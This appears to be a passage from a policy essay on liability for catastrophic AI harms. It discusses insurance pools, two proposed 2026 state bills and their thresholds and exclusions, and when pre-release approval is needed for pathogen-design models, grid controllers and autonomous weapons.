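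The American nuclear insurance pool is large but might not cover the worst accident. Japan's government has put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, perhaps ten times the pool's total. Kierans and colleagues think a similar cap on liability could reward AI companies for adopting strict safety standards. But a cap also protects a company from the full cost of a disaster. Every reactor in the American pool also has a licence from a regulator that can shut it down.

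A pool could work for makers of grid controllers, who have similar products and customers who can pay, but it would do little for pathogen design. Many developers of the 13 biological tools that RAND Europe and its partners rated "Red" couldn't contribute nearly as much as the operator of one reactor, and even if they all did, they would raise only about $2 billion.

### The model bills of July 2026

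In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute proposed two state laws that would make it easier to sue developers of the most powerful AI. The stricter one, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They would be strictly liable if a model that can work in at least two domains, such as language and planning, caused

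- 100 deaths;
- 500 serious injuries;
- more than $1 billion in property damage; or
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

Deaths, injuries and property damage could add up over a year. Every large developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the whole harm, and none could use a contract to make its customers pay. But the bill doesn't require insurance, so victims of the largest disasters might receive only a fraction of their losses.

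The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* has no catastrophe threshold, but victims would have to show that the model was defective. It would help them do so by making developers keep logs and test results for six years and letting a court draw conclusions against a company that failed to produce them. It could also cover models below 10²⁶ FLOP if they were general and dangerous enough.

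Both bills exclude models designed and deployed exclusively for one well-defined task in a constrained environment. The ARCH Act's exclusion is badly worded because it refers to a "high-capability AI model", a term the act never defines, instead of a "frontier AI model". The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) makes clear that the institute means to leave out narrow, single-task tools. But if a large AI company also sold a grid controller that could analyse and plan, a court might treat it as a frontier model. The same controller from a small company would fall outside the act because that company had never passed the computation threshold.

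There is a reasonable case for exempting narrow tools from strict liability. The largest developers can pay more than a small software company, which strict liability might bankrupt without compensating many victims. A narrow system is also easier to test, so a victim's expert has a better chance of showing what a careful developer would have done. Cars and medical devices already have their own regulators. A bill that affects only a few large companies also faces less opposition.

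However, the exclusion fits badly with the institute's reasons for strict liability. The institute's leading example of a catastrophe is AI that helps to develop a biological weapon, which a narrow model might also do. The institute argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory, and this is equally true of a company that makes only targeting software. The annual count of deaths would cover a fleet of drones that wrongly killed 100 people one at a time, but the exclusion would protect the maker if each drone did one task in a constrained area.

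The ARCH Act's exclusion makes sense for cars and small grid controllers, but not for pathogen design. Deleting it would change little, though, because even Evo 2 falls far below the bill's computation threshold, and the bill separately exempts accredited universities. If legislators removed the exclusion, the threshold and the university exemption, many of the new defendants would still have too little money to compensate the victims of an epidemic.

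### Approval before release

Ramakrishnan warns that liability can also discourage companies from studying a risk if the results could help someone sue them. A regulator that requires companies to test for risks removes that choice. Published standards would help victims in later lawsuits because, as Lawfare notes, courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness.

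Liability is a reasonable main rule where the developer or its insurer could pay for the worst likely accident and investigators could find the cause. A controller for a village grid and a tool that tests one client's network both meet these conditions. A controller for a whole region needs outside approval and compulsory insurance, since a long blackout could kill people and cost more than the developer owns. Autonomous weapons also need approval because legal immunity blocks most claims, and the government that uses them should pay victims from a fund without requiring them to sue.

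Pathogen-design models are the models that most need approval before release. A court order could stop a developer that tried to avoid the approval process, but a judge would need evidence of the danger, which the public rarely has unless someone has already tested the model. Aguirre wants legislation to state when judges may order a halt. The ARCH Act is less clear on this point. It lets a state's attorney general ask for a halt, but the only duty it creates for developers is to pay after a catastrophe.

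A court order to halt use would be hardest to get for weapons. In 2008 the Supreme Court lifted whale-protection limits that lower courts had placed on the US Navy's use of sonar in training, because it gave more weight to the Navy's need to train. The government would probably make the same argument if someone challenged an autonomous weapon, so Congress would have to set the conditions for approval itself.

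In high-consequence domains, a developer should remain strictly liable after its system is approved, at least up to the amount it can insure. Shavell points out that a company that only has to follow safety rules doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so it may still do too much of a dangerous activity. Aguirre, by contrast, would eventually let compliance with regulation become the safe harbor.
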